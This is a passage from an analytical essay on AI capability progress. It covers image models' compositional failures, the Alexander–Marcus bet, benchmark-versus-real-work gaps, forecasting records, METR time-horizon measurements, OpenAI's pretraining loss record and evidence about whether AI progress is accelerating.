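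| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

*Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported an unofficial count of four for Imagen 3. Gwern, a writer both sides had accepted as judge, agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

The bet was fairly easy to win because it allowed ten attempts per prompt. A model that gets a prompt right 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). GPT-4o's result is stronger than the terms required, because all five of its pictures were first attempts.

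GPT-4o also differs from DALL-E 2 in using one model for both the text and the picture, so the prompt doesn't have to pass through a separate matching system like CLIP. OpenAI has published too little about GPT-4o's training to show how much of the improvement came from this design.

### Marcus and Davis's objection

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and developers can fix known failures one by one. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms,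 the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

Marcus and Davis have argued for years that image models connect words and pictures only loosely. In an essay on similar errors, they call the relation "superficial and unpredictable". Individual successes can't refute this, because a general ability should carry over to prompts nobody has tried before.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of GPT-4o's progress, though. Marcus found that it correctly drew a scene that wasn't among the bet's prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. It did worst with unusual numbers of body parts and with long lists of requirements. Alexander also found that it had trouble with long lists. It couldn't quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball and reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder and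 a key in the raven's mouth.

Alexander attributes such failures to something like a limited working memory and expects better planning to fix them, whereas Marcus blames limits inherent in language models. Marcus predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered a new bet. One of Marcus's best-known examples, from 2022, was that models couldn't draw a horse riding an astronaut. But Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

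### Relations, counting and text in 2026

The best models now follow simple prompts with few errors. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the top score on GenEval, a benchmark of objects, colours, counts and positions, was 0.61 when it came out in 2023, and that recent models reach about 0.90. Even the recent scores may be too low. *EPIC* (2026) describes a check of 227 pictures that GenEval's software had marked wrong, in which GPT-5.5 rated 190 as meeting the requirements.

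Image models still have difficulty combining a prompt's requirements. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, on scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Human annotators recorded what was in each picture, and a program checked their records against the prompt. The best model was right 98% of the time on requirements about single objects, but 53% of the time on the most complex conditional rules about several objects.

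The best model's accuracy also fell from 84% with one requirement to 20% with several. Some decline is unavoidable, because a model with an independent 84% chance of meeting each requirement would meet three at once 59% of the time and six 35% of the time. The actual 20% is lower than both, so the requirements probably interfere with one another. This fits what Alexander and Marcus saw with their longer prompts.

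Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts that the best models fail. Their 801 tasks include drawing 23 dice that add up to 131 and a compass needle that points at the setting sun. In the strict scoring, a picture gets credit only if it meets every requirement:

| System | Written text | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
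| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | 62.2% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4% | 40.8% | 26.7% | 40.5% |

The researchers chose these tasks for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. The last two rows show that GPT-Image-2.5's overall score more than doubled when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. On tasks that require a calculation first, such as the dice, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. Many of the failures therefore came from not working out what to draw. Rewriting didn't help with spatial tasks, where the strict score fell.

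GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw the picture instead of generating pixels, and a program can easily repeat a shape exactly 35 times. The results were more accurate but less attractive.

Image models now spell well when the request is simple. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) reports that its model got 89.2% of words right in pictures with two pieces of text and 85.7% in pictures with five. The lower text scores in the table come from prompts with extra conditions, such as 12 printed lines that all end in "-ation".

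Image models that anyone can download have improved least at handling negation. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested 11 such models or versions of them. On average, the models drew an object in the requested colour 85.0% of the time, but when the prompt asked for something such as "a non-red cup", only 31.3% of the pictures were right, even though any other colour would have counted.

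Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, had people check images from two downloadable models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. The thing the prompt ruled out was still visible in 87.3% of them. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the downloadable models averaged 0.027, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those scores come from software that often disagreed with the human judges, so they are better evidence that GPT-Image-1.5 was ahead than of how often it left out what the prompt ruled out.

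## What the cases share, how they differ, and what they show about the pace of progress

Image models still often draw what a prompt tells them to leave out, and protein predictors are still poor at ranking possible drugs, but both do things that no system could do in 2019. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues relied on comparisons like these in 2023 when they argued that AI could outperform people in many critical fields within a decade or two. Four successes can support such a broad forecast only if they were typical and had a cause that would continue. We can now check both conditions against three more years of measurements.

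### The four abilities compared

| | Writing software | Bar exam | Protein structures | Images from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Language model fine-tuned on code (Codex) | General language model (GPT-4) | Specialised network (AlphaFold 2) | Diffusion models (DALL-E 2, Imagen) |
| Training data | General text, then 159 GB of Python | Public and licensed text | Measured structures and protein sequences | Images with captions |
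| Test | HumanEval, 164 short functions | Simulated Uniform Bar Exam | CASP14 | FID and human ratings on COCO captions |
| Blind test? | Partly: new problems, but OpenAI wrote them | Partly: new essay questions, but the graders knew the writer | Yes: unpublished structures, independent assessors | No: public captions, and the developers ran the tests |
| First striking result | 28.8% in one attempt (2021) | 297 or 298 points out of 400 (2023) | Median score of 92.4 out of 100 (2020) | Raters preferred Imagen's picture to a photograph 39.5% of the time (2022) |
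| Gap between test and use | In 2023, the best model fixed 2% of real GitHub issues | Lawyers filed briefs with invented cases | A structure doesn't show which drugs will bind | DALL-E 2 matched about 22% of prompts with unusual relations |

Developers trained all of these systems on examples with known right answers, so an algorithm could calculate the error on an enormous number of examples without a person grading them. Developers have no such answers for training a system to choose a good research question or advise a client.

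The quality of the tests varied much more. Only CASP combined unseen problems, outside assessors and independent measurements to check the answers against, so the protein structure result, which came from the system least like a chatbot, was the most trustworthy of the four.

Every test was also narrower than the job it was meant to represent, and this gap has closed fastest in software. By 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete 70% of a set of newly written programming tasks on real projects, while the best model finished about 27% of complete legal assignments and no AI-designed drug had full US approval. One likely reason is that a coding agent can run its program and find a mistake within seconds, whereas a drug trial takes years. Software still has a gap, however, because project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to a March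 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*.

### From four successes to fast progress in general

People who cite these results seldom spell out the whole argument. It needs something like the following premises:

1. The four results are typical of what is happening in AI.
2. They have a common cause, which is larger neural networks trained with more data and computing power.
3. The rise in test scores reflects an equally large rise in ability.
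4. Companies can keep increasing the cause.

If all of these are true, AI should improve about as quickly at many other kinds of work.

People listed these results because they were impressive, and someone who picked other results from the same documents could have argued that progress had stalled. In the table where OpenAI reported the bar exam score, GPT-4 got 30 points out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, while the older GPT-3.5 got 36. GPT-4 also had a very low rating in programming contests and scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on three exams that involve writing.

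Later results would have undermined that argument. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Several prominent failures of 2023 thus became successes within three years, so the original selection is less misleading than it might have been. Some abilities did stall, however. Scores for predicting the structures of single proteins have hardly risen since 2022, mostly because little room for improvement remains.

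It is hard to attribute all four advances to a single cause. AlphaFold 2 was far smaller than GPT-2 and had a design specific to proteins. Image generation improved largely through a new method, diffusion, which let GLIDE beat the larger DALL-E. Only the coding and bar exam results came from scaling up general language models, and since both came from OpenAI's GPT models, they are hardly independent evidence for the effect of scaling.

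Bender (2026), a linguist, makes a more radical version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence*. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that using one name for protein predictors, chess programs and language models suggests that a single technology can do everything. This is a good reason not to treat AlphaFold's success as evidence about GPT-4, but calling the technologies unrelated goes too far. AlphaFold, language models and image generators all use attention, and Imagen uses a language model to process its prompts. The systems have also grown closer together since 2023, and GPT-4o, for example, produces both text and pictures.

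How large a jump seems also depends on the measure. GPT-4 scored 85 points more than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, enough to turn a clear fail into a clear pass. On Codeforces, GPT-4 had a rating of 392 and GPT-3.5 had 260, both in the bottom 5% of users. The bar exam improvement looks much larger because many human candidates score between the two models, while very few Codeforces users have ratings that low. OpenAI's choice of comparison group made the bar exam jump look larger still.

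### What forecasters expected

If progress had been as surprising as many people felt it was, forecasts should have missed it. Some did, but others were close.

At the end of December 2022, GPT-3.5 could answer only half of the multiple-choice questions on the bar exam. Bommarito and Katz expected a language model to pass that part within 0 to 18 months, and GPT-4 did so within about three months. The range started at zero, so a model could not have passed earlier than forecast, but the forecast was still useful because they made it while the best model they had tested was failing.

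OpenAI made a more precise forecast before it finished training GPT-4. Its researchers trained smaller models in a similar way, using at most a thousandth of the computing power, and measured how often each one solved problems from HumanEval. They then fitted a curve to the results:

$$-\mathrm{E}[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

$C$ is the computing power used in training, $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants estimated from the small models, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over a group of problems. The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as success becomes rarer. If a small model solves each problem in a group on 10% of its attempts, the left-hand side is 2.30. If each tenfold increase in computing power then reduces this number by 30%, three such increases bring it to 0.79, which corresponds to a pass rate of 45%.

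OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the remaining 149 into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The 15 missing problems matter, though they are few, because a new ability would first appear on problems that every small model fails. Small models solve the hardest problems so rarely that nobody can measure their success rate, so the method can predict an ability only if weaker models already have some of it. The curve predicts how much improvement a given amount of computing power will bring, but not when a company will pay for that computing power.

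Some trends reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

People forecasting the whole field without OpenAI's private data usually underestimated progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of difficult problems from school maths contests, but the actual score was 50.3%. They were slightly too optimistic about another benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers handle deliberately altered pictures. They predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

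The Forecasting Research Institute got similar results from a tournament it held in 2022 for specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. When it scored the forecasts in 2025, it found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, while AI specialists had given 24.6%. For a gold medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped, but the specialists also thought these results were unlikely.

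AI researchers quickly moved their forecasts earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading conferences when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined answer was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047. These dates deserve little trust, however, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the 2023 answer was 2116. That is 69 years later, a gap about five times as large as the 13-year change between the two surveys.

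Forecasts could also be too optimistic. Forecasters on Metaculus were confident that an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet by the end of 2023, and experts expected AI tools to speed up the programmers in METR's first trial, but both groups were wrong. In these examples, people tended to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how well a system would meet all the requirements of a picture or help in a real job. The examples are few, but this pattern would be expected if systems do better on tests than in practical use.

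### The length of tasks that models can complete

HumanEval and the bar exam can't measure progress up to 2026 because the best models have little left to gain on them. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so it can compare GPT-2 and the models of 2026 on one scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to do more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then has each model try every task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

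$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly this chance falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person exactly $h$, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 12 hours and $\beta = 1$, the model would have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task.

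A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates for some leading models are:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
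|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The o3 figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method. The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors. METR has revised its set of tasks since making the earlier estimates, so small differences between rows mean little.

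The last estimate is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. But this uncertainty affects the estimated pace of progress less than it affects the estimated time horizon. Going from five minutes to 12 hours in 35 months means doubling about every 4.9 months. The doubling time would be 5.8 months if the true horizon were 5.3 hours, and 3.6 months if it were 66 hours.

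ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and reached a similar conclusion. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Whether METR gave the hardest tasks to better people remains untested. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and this could change the trend.

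Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.6, released within weeks, solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four reliably. Cotra then expected more than 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

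METR published a new version in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the general trend, but the models did badly on work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

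### Paid work and records from inside companies

Even METR's long software tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. They have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and the people METR times on them are new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the result as a whole.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this gap from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, benchmark scores implied horizons for the companies' models that were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026.

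Naam calculated the benchmark side of this comparison by converting another index into hours, because METR had not measured all of the models. Some tasks employees give a model may also be impossible for anyone to complete from the instructions, which would shorten the internal horizon. These problems make the factor of 33 rough, but they probably can't explain all of it, because it is consistent with METR's own warnings about messy work.

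The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something closer to ordinary paid work. Agents get real freelance projects in fields such as design, animation and architecture, and they succeed only if human judges find their work at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

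This is strong evidence of fast progress outside programming, although the speed again depends on the measure. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%, so most attempts to hand over a whole project would still fail.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

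$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The text consists of $N$ pieces, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one half, the loss $L$ would be 0.69 with natural logarithms. Its perplexity, $e^L$, would be 2, so the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Unlike a benchmark, this measure has no pass mark and can keep showing improvement for a long time.

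In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the six months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

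Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet time horizons grew from minutes to hours in that period. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

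The 2023 argument that larger training runs would bring further progress was therefore right that progress would continue, but partly wrong about why. At OpenAI, progress came mainly from a different kind of training during the years when pretraining was improving slowly.

The sudden change in 2026 needs an explanation because it is the opposite of what scaling laws would lead us to expect. In 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss with a curve of the form $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, where $C$ is computing power, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the decline should slow as spending grows steadily.

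The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed the problem, applied the accumulated improvements and then used computing power it already had, the loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research.

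Part of the change could also be a measurement error. A program called a tokenizer splits text into pieces for a model to read, and OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. A model that reads longer pieces has to predict more at a time, so its loss per piece tends to be higher. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the record would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. This error could not explain the steep fall, which came much later.

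Anthropic's chief science officer has since published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without any change in loss.

### Did progress speed up?

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a constant percentage rate, even though each doubling adds more hours than the last. By that measure, progress has sped up only if the doubling time has shortened.

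Long-term data support the case for steady progress. METR found that a constant doubling time fits the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. When METR (2026) added more tasks in January, the doubling time for the whole period changed only from 195.8 to 196.5 days. Progress on some other tests has also been steady. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that a single straight line fits the results of WeirdML V2, a test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

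But the doubling time does seem to have shortened within that period. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which made progress roughly 50% faster than before. METR's revised tasks also lowered the estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or a tenfold increase per year.

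Other measures support a speed-up. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and its rate of increase roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. WeirdML V2 may be an exception because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of restricted test. That would also limit the finding, because the speed-up would have been greatest on the tasks companies trained their models to do.

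It is less clear whether AI is now speeding up its own development, which could make progress faster and faster. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

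A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different interpretation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the field did not become four times as fast. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in reinforcement learning, made a year later.

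The new loss figures are inconclusive because the broader indexes show no matching change in 2026. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that allow long reasoning.

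Several measures therefore give good support for a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times since 2024, at least for work that a program can check. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is weaker, and outsiders can't examine much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, and METR said that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.
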